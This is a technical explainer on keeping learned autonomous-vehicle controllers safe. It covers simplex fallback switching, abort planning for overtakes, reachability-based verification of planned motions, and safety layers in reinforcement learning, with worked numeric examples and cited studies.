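Harm can become unavoidable before it occurs, so the decision module must test whether the vehicle is in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback controller can avoid the harm at all future times. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which no controller can stop in time.

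Let x be the current state, u the learned controller's command, f(x, u) the state one control step later and R the set of recoverable states. The module follows this rule:

if f(x, u) is in R, apply u; otherwise, use the fallback controller

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) states the same condition in reverse. It defines an action as unrecoverable if it would lead, within one time step, to a state where the fallback controller can no longer guarantee safety.

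The proof is by induction. Suppose the vehicle starts in R. If the module accepts the command, the next state is in R because the module has checked that it is. If the module rejects the command, the fallback controller takes over inside R and keeps the vehicle there, since every state along a successful recovery is itself recoverable. R is therefore an invariant set, meaning that some control law can keep a vehicle that starts in R there for ever. The vehicle stays in R whatever the network commands, provided that the prediction f is correct, the brakes perform as assumed and the switch takes effect in time.

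Engineers can calculate R in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues note that this becomes intractable for complex systems. The alternative is to simulate the recovery manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends safely, such as with the vehicle stopped in a safe place. This works better when the surroundings change, but the forecast is less accurate for longer manoeuvres. The simulation also checks only separate points in time, so a violation could occur between them.

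### When to abandon the overtake

The recovery manoeuvre for the overtake is to brake and return behind the truck. In the running example, the fallback controller brakes at 4 m/s² until the ego vehicle is 20 m behind the truck again. We ignore lateral movement. Let g be the distance in metres that the ego vehicle has gained on the truck since pulling out.

To finish, the ego vehicle must gain another 60 − g metres at 5 m/s, while it and the oncoming car approach each other at 50 m/s:

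clear road to finish = 50 × (60 − g)/5 = 10 × (60 − g)

To abort, it must lose the g metres again. After t seconds of braking, its gain on the truck is g + 5t − 2t², which reaches zero at

t = (5 + √(25 + 8g))/4

The oncoming car covers 25t in that time and the ego vehicle 25t − 2t², so

clear road to abort = 50t − 2t²

After a gain of 20 m, the abort takes 4.65 s and needs about 190 m of clear road, while finishing needs 400 m.

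| Gained on the truck | Clear road to finish | Clear road to abort | Speed at the end of the abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 500 m | 160 m | 9.8 m/s |
| 20 m | 400 m | 190 m | 6.4 m/s |
| 30 m | 300 m | 210 m | 3.7 m/s |
| 38 m | 220 m | 220 m | 1.9 m/s |
| 45 m | 150 m | 230 m | 0.4 m/s |

The two distances are equal near 38 m, at about 220 m. Aborting needs less road before that point and finishing needs less after it, so the fallback controller needs both manoeuvres. With both available, the ego vehicle never needs more than about 220 m of clear road to complete one of them safely, compared with the 300 m needed to finish from the point where the vehicles' centres align.

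A module that tests only the present state can switch too late to preserve the safety guarantee. Suppose it decides once a second, the ego vehicle has gained 20 m and an oncoming car is 230 m away. Aborting needs only 190 m of clear road, so the module lets the learned controller continue. One second later, the ego vehicle has gained 25 m and the oncoming car is 180 m away. Aborting now needs 200 m and finishing needs 350 m, so the ego vehicle can do neither safely. A module that tests the state one step ahead avoids this by aborting at a gain of 20 m whenever the clear road is less than 250 m. With ten decisions a second, that threshold falls to about 195 m.

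Switching too early reduces performance. A vehicle with a camera range of 250 m could never overtake if the module required enough clear road to finish the manoeuvre. The same camera is just sufficient if the module allows overtakes that may have to be aborted. The worst case then requires about 222 m, plus 5 m for the tenth of a second between decisions. At one decision a second, the requirement rises to 272 m, beyond the camera's range. Even at ten decisions a second, a half-second brake delay would add 25 m, for a total of 252 m. An oncoming car at 35 m/s would raise the worst case to about 280 m before any delay.

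The abort also ends at a very low speed. From a gain of 20 m, the ego vehicle returns to its lane at 6.4 m/s (23 km/h), behind a truck driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h). From 38 m, it returns at little more than walking pace. With the RSS values used for the truck, a car following at 20 m/s would need a gap of about 63 m to the ego vehicle in the 6.4 m/s case. If traffic has closed up behind the truck, the ego vehicle may have no safe gap to merge into.

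The ego vehicle could return to its lane earlier, because it is by then slower than the truck and can merge safely with a gap much shorter than 20 m. If it returns 5 m behind the truck, the abort from a gain of 20 m needs about 140 m instead of 190 m and ends at about 12 m/s. A good fallback controller therefore brakes no longer than necessary, and its safety proof must cover the traffic behind as well as the oncoming car.

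### Handing control back

The decision module can also return control to the learned controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does so once the system is safe and stable. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which keep the fallback controller active until a stated release condition holds, from unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the vehicle is back in the safe set.

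An unlatched system can alternate rapidly between the controllers. Suppose the ego vehicle has gained 20 m, the oncoming car is 245 m away and the module, which again decides once a second, starts an abort. After one second of braking, the ego vehicle is slower, and a command to hold its speed would pass the test again. The module would return control, even though the vehicle cannot finish the overtake. Each step is safe, but the vehicle may alternate between braking and driving on. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such chatter wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. A common remedy is hysteresis, which makes the threshold for returning control stricter than the threshold for taking it away. For an overtake, a sensible condition for returning control is that the ego vehicle is back in its own lane.

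*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* treats endless switching between the learned and fallback controllers as a separate problem in the proof, because a vehicle that keeps switching may stay safe but never reach its goal. One solution is a counter that leaves the fallback controller in charge permanently after a set number of switches. Another is a timer that keeps the fallback controller in charge for a minimum time whenever it takes over, and permanently after a deadline.

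Slower alternation between the controllers is harder to prevent. After an abort, the learned controller may pull out again in the same circumstances and trigger another abort. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, acknowledge that the two controllers can interfere with each other and impede progress towards the goal. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) addresses this by retraining the learned controller to imitate the fallback controller's interventions. In its experiments, this improved safety and performance, even when the fallback controller's model of the vehicle was inexact.

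Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, estimate the learned controller's feasible set, the states from which it would stay safe indefinitely without help. A second network corrects the controller's commands only when the vehicle is outside this set but can still return to it safely, and stops once the vehicle is back. In 1,708 simulated urban scenarios, this reduced safety incidents by 48 per cent. The theoretical guarantee assumes exact knowledge of the feasible set, the set of recoverable states and how the traffic will move. The implementation estimates both sets with neural networks, which is one likely reason why some incidents remained.

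A smoother alternative to switching is to mix the commands of both controllers, as in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019). But a mixture of two safe plans can be unsafe. For example, at a gain of 38 m with 220 m of clear road, the ego vehicle can either brake fully and drop back or hold its speed and finish the manoeuvre, but if it brakes at half strength it can't do either in time.

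### A planner built to abort

Palatti, Aksjonov and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Safe Abortable Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Driving*, developed a planner with no learned components that could serve as the fallback for a learned controller. A state machine selects one of four manoeuvres: keep the lane, follow the vehicle ahead, overtake or abort. Each manoeuvre has a target position and speed. When aborting, the car aims for a point behind the vehicle it was overtaking and a speed below that vehicle's.

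The planner then calculates two sets of positions. The safe set contains positions where a risk score is below a threshold. The score rises steeply near road edges and other vehicles, with extra speed-dependent margins in front of and behind each vehicle. The reachable set contains the positions the ego vehicle can reach within the planning horizon, given its steering limits. At every time step, the planner selects the position in both sets closest to the manoeuvre's target.

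To move the vehicle towards this intermediate point, model predictive control computes the best sequence of accelerations and steering angles over a short horizon, subject to limits on the vehicle and an exclusion zone around each obstacle. It repeats the calculation as the vehicle moves. The same optimiser handles all four manoeuvres.

In the main simulation, the ego vehicle drove at up to 10 m/s behind a vehicle travelling at 5 m/s. It began to overtake at 9.9 s, aborted at 12.8 s and merged back. It tried again at 23.7 s, completed the overtake and returned to normal lane keeping at 30.6 s. Palatti and colleagues report similar results at speeds of up to 20 m/s with the same parameters.

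These simulations show that one planner can carry out both manoeuvres smoothly, but not that it will abort in time. A manual request or a heuristic prediction of a collision triggers the switch, and Palatti and colleagues acknowledge that deciding when to switch is not trivial. The optimiser cannot check that the whole abort will succeed, because its horizon is only 1 s and the abort in the running example takes 4.65 s. The planner also assumes that the vehicle detects others within 20 m, a distance that the two cars in the running example close in 0.4 s. On a fast rural road, it would need to see much further ahead and have a decision module that tests recoverability.

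### Proofs for driving systems

*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies the full architecture to lane changes. The system, Simplex-Drive, combines a reinforcement-learning policy with a fallback controller based on velocity obstacles. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead the ego vehicle into another road user, usually assuming the other keeps its current velocity. A verified module switches between the two controllers, and Chen and colleagues prove the combined design correct. They report that in simulated lane changes in dense traffic, Simplex-Drive always kept the vehicle safe without reducing performance, even when the policy would have left the safe states. A lane change among vehicles travelling the same way is easier to recover from than an overtake, because no vehicle approaches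 head-on.

Genin, Dietrich and colleagues, in *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, tested a formally verified fallback controller in simulation and on a 1/5-scale vehicle. The main controller combines learned and physics-based methods. It weighs progress, smoothness and distance from obstacles in a single score, so it can accept small safety margins. The fallback controller intervenes only in critical states, where only a limited set of actions can keep future collisions avoidable. It allows for uncertainty in how the vehicle and the obstacles move.

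Genin and colleagues write that this design rules out collisions, but they report that it "significantly reduces" their number in demanding simulations. Both statements can be true because the proof applies only while the vehicle and obstacles stay within the modelled limits. The simulations are evidence that the design reduces collisions, but they do not support a claim of zero collisions.

RSS can supply the switching rule directly. The decision module monitors the RSS condition, and the fallback controller carries out the proper response. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* goes further by placing one fallback controller behind another. The case is again a car that must cross lanes and stop on the shoulder:

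- The main controller is a research prototype from Mazda that samples many short paths and selects the cheapest. It is not a learned controller, but the proof treats it as a black box.
- Behind it is a goal-aware controller, which guarantees that the car reaches the stopping place without a collision if all other vehicles hold their speed.
- If another vehicle changes speed, a collision-avoiding controller takes over. It gives up the guarantee of reaching the goal and keeps the guarantee of no collision, as long as nobody hits the car from behind.

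No simulated run ended in a collision, and the ego vehicle reached its stopping place whenever the other vehicles did not brake. In one run, another vehicle braked for half a second just as the ego vehicle was speeding up to merge. The collision-avoiding controller slowed the ego vehicle and then returned control, and the ego vehicle merged as planned. When the other vehicle braked for two seconds, the goal-aware controller made the ego vehicle merge further back, and it still reached its stopping place.

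An overtake could use the same layers. One controller would finish the pass if the oncoming car held its speed, and another would abort if the oncoming car sped up. Guaranteeing a safe abort would be harder than on a one-way road, because the overtaking car could not rely on stopping in its current lane.

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* examines the decision module in more detail using Event-B, a method for building a model in stages and proving that each stage is consistent with the one before. The team derived the switching condition while attempting the proof. The learned controller may stay in charge only if the fallback controller could still succeed after two more control cycles at maximum acceleration. Looking only one cycle ahead would leave no time for the switch to take effect.

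In the running example, the second cycle adds about 6 m to the clear road needed after a gain of 20 m at ten decisions a second, and about 60 m at one decision a second. In the model, other vehicles hold their speed. The model omits perception error, for which the team suggests safety margins. The software could not complete the proofs automatically, so the team guided all of them by hand.

### Fallbacks without a proof

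Many practical systems use a fallback controller that has not been proven safe. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to imitate 300 hours of human driving and added a rule-based layer that checks each trajectory the network proposes for physical feasibility, traffic violations and conflicts with the predicted paths of other road users. If a trajectory fails, the layer selects the most similar acceptable one from a set of simple manoeuvres: hold speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop.

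| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer removed 95 per cent of the collisions but increased passive driving, in which the car falls behind the recorded human driver, by about 30 per cent. It had a similar effect on networks trained on much less data. The remaining rate is one collision every 217 miles (350 km) in simulation. The count is strict, since it includes any approach within 5 cm of a vehicle, obstacle or road edge, but the rate is still far from a guarantee. Vitelli and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that even immature planners can be deployed safely.

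The team also drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with human safety drivers, and the fallback layer was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the driving time. In one simulated failure relevant to overtaking, the network had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory could not restore a comfortable distance. The layer had accepted the earlier trajectory because it did not limit how close the car came to the line and did not fully allow for prediction errors. A recoverability test should prevent this kind of late switching.

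A simpler override leaves the learned controller active but sets a minimum for its braking. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) calculate one minimum from the time headway, which is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed, and another from the time to collision. If the network's braking command is below either minimum, the vehicle applies the larger minimum instead. During training, these interventions also prevent crashes, and the network learns from them which actions to avoid.

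The rule works for its purpose, following a vehicle on a highway, but it would obstruct the overtake in the running example. At 25 m/s and 20 m behind the truck, the time headway is 0.8 s, and the rule requires 70 per cent of full braking. The ego vehicle could not pull out at that speed unless another rule first detected that it was changing lanes.

### Production systems with two driving stacks

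Car manufacturers and suppliers have begun to combine an end-to-end model with a classical stack of separate modules. NVIDIA's (2025) diagram of its Halos safety system shows both receiving the same sensor data. Their outputs pass through safety guardrails and checks for anomalies and uncertainty, and the vehicle's controls then receive either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. The layout resembles the simplex architecture, with the modular stack as the fallback controller.

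NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. NVIDIA describes it as a "Level 2++" system with a safety-first architecture that combines classical perception with end-to-end models. The plus signs are a commercial label. At Level 2 of the standard scale of driving automation, a human driver must supervise the system at all times and is therefore the last fallback.

According to NVIDIA, the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified its development process and the DriveOS 6.0 operating system to the highest integrity level of ISO 26262, a standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems. These assessments support confidence in the hardware, software and engineering process, but they do not establish that the system will switch to the fallback while it can still succeed.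 To show that, NVIDIA would have to publish the switching condition, the proof for the fallback and the assumptions behind it, or at least test results for the combined system. Its overview contains none of these.

Having two stacks protects against a planning error that only one of them makes, but it protects less against an error they share. For example, if a truck hides an oncoming car from the sensors, neither stack can plan for the car.

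### When the fallback does harm

A vehicle without a human driver needs a fallback that ends the trip safely. The usual goal is a minimal risk condition, which the engineering body SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The safest place to stop depends on the situation. Stopping on the shoulder is usually better than stopping in a traffic lane, and stopping in the oncoming lane halfway through an overtake may be the worst option.

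A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed that a fallback manoeuvre can itself injure someone. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which braked but also hit them. According to the suspension order that the California Department of Motor Vehicles issued later that month, the Cruise car stopped completely and then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath it. It travelled about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7 miles per hour (11 km/h) before stopping again.

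Cruise explained in its November 2023 recall report to the US road safety regulator that its collision detection software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after that type of crash, when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after such a crash. It estimated that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

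The car had already stopped when it began to pull over, so the fallback manoeuvre added a danger that staying still would have avoided. Proving that the path to the kerb was clear of other traffic would not have helped, because the person was under the car. The decision to start a fallback manoeuvre therefore needs the same scrutiny as the manoeuvre itself, including a check that the vehicle can move without hurting anyone.

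## Checking planned motions against every possible movement of other traffic

The abort distances for the overtake assume that the oncoming car holds its speed. If its driver speeds up, an abort that starts at the last safe moment comes too late. Set-based verification instead calculates every position that other road users could reach over the next few seconds, under stated limits on their motion, and accepts a plan only if the ego vehicle stays clear of all of them.

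The reachable set of a vehicle contains all the states it could occupy at a given time, under given limits on its motion. *SanDRA* uses reachable sets alongside forecasts of the most likely movements. The forecasts help it plan around other drivers, but only the reachable sets can support a proof of safety, because drivers sometimes make unlikely movements.

The check runs while the vehicle is driving. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this with verifying a trained policy in advance, which would have to cover every traffic situation the car could meet and be repeated after each update. An online check covers only the current situation but must finish within a fraction of a second.

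### Calculating where other traffic could be

Exact reachable sets are impossible to compute for realistic vehicle models, so the methods compute a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, combine three limits on what another vehicle can do:

- It accelerates, brakes and swerves at no more than 11.5 m/s².
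- It stays in the lanes open to it, does not reverse, has limited engine power and exceeds the speed limit by at most 20 per cent.
- It keeps a safe distance from the ego vehicle where traffic law requires this.

Each limit gives a set of possible positions. The vehicle must be in all of these sets, so the layer keeps only their overlap.

Suppose the oncoming car in the running example can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s², and never exceeds 30 m/s, which is 20 per cent above the speed limit of 25 m/s. The table shows how far the car could have travelled and how much road it could occupy, including its length of 5 m.

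| Time ahead | Shortest distance | Longest distance | Road it could occupy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 21 m | 26 m | 10 m |
| 2 s | 34 m | 54 m | 25 m |
| 4 s | 39 m | 114 m | 80 m |
| 6 s | 39 m | 174 m | 140 m |

The set grows quickly because the car could have stopped or could be driving at full speed. A long forecast therefore leaves little free road. The planner in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) has to forecast traffic for as long as its emergency manoeuvre takes. Gentle braking would be more comfortable, but it would lengthen the forecast and make the layer reject more plans. As a compromise, the planner brakes at 4 m/s², the same rate as in the running example.

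Traffic rules keep the predicted sets small enough to be useful. A car that can accelerate sideways at 11.5 m/s² can cross a 3.5 m lane in about 0.8 s. Without the rule that vehicles stay in their permitted lanes, every oncoming car would block both sides of the road, and no plan on a two-way road would pass the check. The guarantee, called legal safety, therefore holds as long as other road users obey the rules used in the prediction. When Wang and Althoff's layer detects that a vehicle has broken one of these rules, it loosens or drops the corresponding limit. This makes later plans safer, but the automated vehicle may already be following a plan that relied on the rule.

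The simplest way to apply a traffic rule is to calculate every position other traffic could reach and delete the illegal ones. This can leave in positions that are legal in themselves but reachable only through an illegal move, such as a place ahead of another car on a road where passing is forbidden. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) removes these positions too. The resulting set still contains all legal behaviour but is smaller, so the ego vehicle is more likely to find a safe trajectory.

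As with the RSS parameters, wider limits make the ego vehicle more cautious. If the limits are too narrow, a real car can leave its predicted set, and the proof no longer applies. Engineers therefore test the limits against recorded driving.

### From one verified plan to an endless drive

The layer next calculates the area the ego vehicle would cover along its planned trajectory and checks that this area never overlaps the predicted sets. Checks at separate moments could miss a collision in between, so *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) draws one rectangle around the sets at two consecutive steps.

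A plan that is free of collisions for 2 s may still end with the vehicle travelling at full speed just behind a stationary truck. Each plan therefore includes a fail-safe trajectory, usually a braking manoeuvre, which ends in an invariant set, where the vehicle can remain indefinitely. On a motorway, this can be the set of states at a safe distance behind the vehicle ahead, where a cruise controller with its own safety proof can take over. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires only the fail-safe trajectory to avoid all space that other traffic could occupy, so the intended trajectory may pass through some of that space.

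The safety of an endless drive follows by induction:

1. The vehicle starts with a verified plan, which covers the time until the next decision and then a fail-safe trajectory.
2. Before that decision, the learned controller proposes a new plan, and the layer checks it against newly calculated sets.
3. If the new plan passes, the vehicle adopts it. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the vehicle follows the fail-safe trajectory of the old plan.

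The old fail-safe trajectory is still valid in step 3 because the earlier sets contained everything the other vehicles could do from that time on. The vehicle therefore always has a verified plan. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) prove the general result for any check that never accepts an unsafe action. The check may reject safe actions, which reduces performance but not safety.

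An overtake needs more clear road if the layer allows for every legal movement of the oncoming car. An abort from a gain of 20 m takes 4.65 s, in which the oncoming car could cover 133 m instead of 116 m, so the abort needs 206 m of clear road instead of 190 m. Over the whole overtake, the worst case rises from 222 m to 244 m if the truck holds its speed. The layer must also allow for the distance the cars close before the next decision, which is 5.5 m at ten decisions a second and 22 m at the 0.4 s interval used by Wang and Althoff. A camera range of 250 m is still just sufficient at ten decisions a second, but not with decisions 0.4 s apart.

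The truck is a bigger problem for the check than the oncoming car. If the prediction allows the truck to accelerate at 2 m/s², the truck can match the ego vehicle's speed after 2.5 s, and the ego vehicle gains only another 6 m in that time. The layer could then approve finishing the pass only when it was almost complete. In many countries, a driver who is being overtaken must not speed up, and the prediction has to include this rule for the overtake to be possible.

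### A test on recorded motorway traffic

In their lane-change study, Krasowski and colleagues put such a layer around policies trained by reinforcement learning. They used highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways with two or three lanes per direction. They cut scenarios of about 12.5 s from 5.1 hours of traffic and replaced one vehicle in each with the ego vehicle, which had to reach the replaced vehicle's final position. They trained on 80 per cent of the scenarios and tested on the rest.

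The policy received 16 numbers, including the distances and relative speeds of six surrounding vehicles within 150 m. It chose whether to change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right or stay in its lane. A fourth action, a cruise controller with a safety proof, was reserved for emergencies. The policy earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for a collision, with smaller reward terms for progress and safe distances.

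Before each choice, the layer turned every available action into trajectories of up to 2.7 s and added full braking at the end. This braking trajectory served only to test whether the plan ended in an invariant set, and the vehicle never drove it. The layer then masked every action that failed the check, so the policy could not select it. If no action passed, the cruise controller took over.

The training algorithm was PPO, which reached the goal more often than two alternatives in a preliminary comparison. PPO samples its actions at random during training. In this implementation, the policy selects the action i with the highest value of

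log yᵢ + random noise

where yᵢ is the network's score for the action. Masking sets this sum to minus infinity for unsafe actions. Krasowski and colleagues show that masking does not alter PPO's training objective, because that objective only involves actions the vehicle has taken, and all of these are safe.

The researchers compared an LSTM network, which retains information from earlier time steps, with an MLP network, which does not. They also switched the layer on or off separately for training and testing.

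| Layer in training | Layer in test | Collisions (LSTM / MLP) | Goals reached (LSTM / MLP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1.3% / 0.8% | 95.0% / 97.1% |
| Yes | Yes | 0% / 0% | 87.5% / 75.4% |
| Yes | No | 23% / 27% | 25% / 62% fewer than without the layer in either |
| No | Yes | 0% / 0% | 87% / 87% |

With the layer on, none of the policies caused a collision. This result excludes crashes for which the ego vehicle was not responsible. Recorded vehicles cannot react to the ego vehicle, so some hit it from behind when it moves differently from the vehicle it replaced.

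The layer lowered the goal-reaching rate by 7.5 percentage points for the LSTM and by 21.7 for the MLP. Krasowski and colleagues attribute the layer's caution to dense traffic, where the predicted sets leave little free road. Average speeds were close to those of the original human drivers, so refused or delayed lane changes probably explain most of the missed goals. The goal also favours less cautious driving, because it is a position that a human driver reached within about 12 s, and the human drivers sometimes broke the safe distance that the layer enforces.

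The scenarios provide less evidence about lane changes than their number suggests. The trained policies changed lanes only once in every five scenarios, and the human drivers once in ten, so most scenarios tested little more than following traffic. The policy also could not abort a lane change. This is acceptable when the layer can verify a whole 2 s lane change in advance, but in a 12 s overtake the policy must be able to abort.

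Training took 16 times as long with the layer. Each training step took nearly 49 times as long (5.46 s instead of 0.112 s) because the layer had to generate and check trajectories for every action, but training needed only one million steps instead of three million.

### Masking, replacing and projecting unsafe actions

Masking is one of three ways to connect a safety check to a learned controller. Suppose that during the overtake the policy wants to accelerate at 1 m/s², but only braking at 3 m/s² or harder is safe:

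- With masking, the policy may choose only from the safe range, and might choose to brake at 3.5 m/s².
- With replacement, the layer checks only the policy's own choice. When that fails, it applies a random safe action or, as in the simplex architecture, the command of a fallback controller, such as braking at 4 m/s².
- With projection, the layer applies the safe action closest to the policy's choice, which is braking at 3 m/s².

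Masking suits a short list of actions, because the layer must check all of them. Wang (2022) points out in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* that finding the whole safe range can be intractable for continuous steering and acceleration, and chooses a barrier-based correction instead. Projection needs a measure of how far apart two actions are. Accelerations have a natural one, but a list of manoeuvres does not, because "change left" is no closer to "brake" than "change right" is.

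In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues used five learning algorithms to compare all three methods on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. All three kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average even though it is the simplest. Training also improved when the policy lost some reward each time the layer intervened. Neither task involves traffic, so the ranking may not apply to driving.

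Wang and Althoff apply projection to whole trajectories. Their policy outputs accelerations and steering for the next 2 s. The layer finds the closest safe trajectory by solving one optimisation problem for the speed and then another for the steering. Both problems use the predicted sets as constraints and require the trajectory to end in an invariant set.

The first test gave the layer random commands in 2,816 motorway scenarios of 40 s each. No scenario ended in a collision that the ego vehicle caused, which shows that the guarantee depends little on the quality of the controller. In 11.5 per cent of the scenarios, however, another vehicle caused a collision. In nearly 18 per cent, the layer found no safe plan at the start, although a real driver had been in that situation. A safe plan may have existed in some of these cases, because the layer simplifies the invariant set to speed up the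 calculation.

A policy trained with this layer never caused a collision or left the road during training, and it learned much faster than one without it. The remaining obstacle is computing time, because a check took 473 ms on average on a server processor and the vehicle was meant to replan every 400 ms. Wang and Althoff expect to shorten the check by removing the Python interfaces from their software.

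Masking reduces performance much more in town. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff extended masking to recorded traffic at three junctions in Aachen, Germany. Their policy chose among 63 combinations of lane, direction and acceleration, plus a fail-safe action. One part of the safety layer checked distances and lane changes, and another kept the ego vehicle out of a junction whenever another vehicle might enter it. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which the ego vehicle reached its goal, with the collision rate in brackets.

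| Junction | No safety checks | Lane checks only | Full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bendplatz | 65.9% (4.1%) | 75.8% (1.9%) | 29.9% (0%) |
| Frankenburg | 44.4% (7.2%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 25.3% (0%) |
| Heckstraße | 75.0% (1.4%) | 71.2% (2.4%) | 28.8% (0%) |

The lane checks alone improved both figures at two of the three junctions, so a layer does not always reduce performance. The full layer is so restrictive because the junction check does not account for signs and traffic lights, so the ego vehicle has to wait even for cars that should give way. The team left out a fourth, more complex junction because the ego vehicle mostly stopped there. They expect right-of-way rules to help, for the same reason that lane rules make a two-way road usable. They also left out pedestrians and cyclists, whose movements are harder to limit by rules.

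### Whether the layer belongs in training

A safety layer must be present during training if the car learns on real roads, where any unsafe experiment could hurt someone. In simulation it is optional, and the motorway results suggest a reason to leave it out. The policies trained with the layer had never encountered a dangerous situation, so they had not learned to avoid one. When tested without the layer, they crashed in about a quarter of the scenarios. The policies trained without it crashed in about 1 per cent, and once the layer was added, they reached their goals at least as often as the others.

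If the layer that checks planned motions can fail, it matters whether the policy has learned to avoid danger without it. For example, if the perception system misses an oncoming car, the layer will allow an overtake into that car's path. A policy that learned to avoid danger by itself may still respond to other signs of danger, but a policy that always relied on the layer probably won't. This is an argument for at least some training without the layer.

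*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a safety layer need not limit what the policy can achieve, contrary to the common argument against it. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action. A policy that is optimal in training with this filter, and then drives with the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never violates safety.

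The filtered vehicle always behaves safely, so it cannot do better than the best safe policy. The filter never changes a safe action, so it leaves that policy unaltered and available to the learning algorithm. The result assumes that training always starts from a safe state, that the environment's dynamics do not change over time, and that the algorithm converges.

The motorway results do not contradict this theorem, which compares a filtered policy only with policies that never cause collisions. The policies that reached 95 to 97 per cent of their goals did cause collisions. A layer based on reachable sets is also imperfect because it blocks some safe actions, so the same reasoning guarantees only the best policy among those the layer permits. The high crash rates after removing the layer fit the condition that the same filter must remain in place.

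Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated robot car that had to reach a goal or drive in circles without touching obstacles or walls. Policies trained with a filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one. In the circling task, which rewards fast driving close to the walls, one of the two filters also sped up learning considerably, probably because the policy wasted less time on crashes.

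### Reachability as a game against other drivers

A fail-safe trajectory fixes the ego vehicle's movements in advance, so those movements have to work whatever the other drivers do. The layer can therefore reject situations that an attentive driver could handle. Suppose the ego vehicle has gained 20 m on the truck, and its fail-safe plan is to brake at 4 m/s² and return behind it. If the truck brakes at 8 m/s² at the same moment, the ego vehicle stops 33 m ahead of the truck, still in the oncoming lane. A plan to finish the pass fails if the truck speeds up instead. A driver who watches the truck can drop back if it speeds up and pull in ahead of it if it brakes, as long as the oncoming car is far enough away.

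Hamilton-Jacobi reachability looks for strategies that react in this way. It treats driving as a game in which the ego vehicle tries to keep its distance and the other driver tries to cause a collision. Let x be the joint state of both vehicles and l(x) the distance between them, minus the distance at which they touch. The value function V(x) is the smallest l that will occur if both sides play as well as they can. For short time steps, it satisfies

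V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(x′) }

where u is the ego vehicle's command, w is the other driver's and x′ is the state one step later. The calculation starts at the end of the time horizon, where V = l, and works backwards. In continuous time, the rule becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable set. From these states, the ego vehicle cannot prevent a collision if the other driver does the worst possible thing. From any other state, it can stay safe for the whole horizon by choosing the command u that gives the maximum.

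Following the truck in a single lane is simple enough to solve by hand. The truck's worst move is to brake at its limit of 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle's best reply is to brake at its own limit of 4 m/s². If the horizon is long enough for both to stop, then

V = gap + 20²/(2 × 8) − 25²/(2 × 4) ≈ gap − 53 m

The backward reachable set therefore contains all gaps of up to 53 m, which is the RSS distance for a response time of zero. If the ego vehicle may also steer into a free lane, the set becomes smaller, but the problem no longer has such a simple solution.

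For more complex cases, a computer stores V on a grid of states whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to Oh and colleagues, the method does not scale beyond about six dimensions. *DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses five dimensions for a pair of vehicles: the relative position in two directions, the relative heading and both speeds. Its grid has about 41 million points and took 3 hours to compute.

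An overtake involves both the truck and the oncoming car, and the second vehicle adds four dimensions, for a total of nine. At the same resolution, the grid would have about 200 trillion points, and if the computing time grew in proportion, the calculation would take about 1,750 years.

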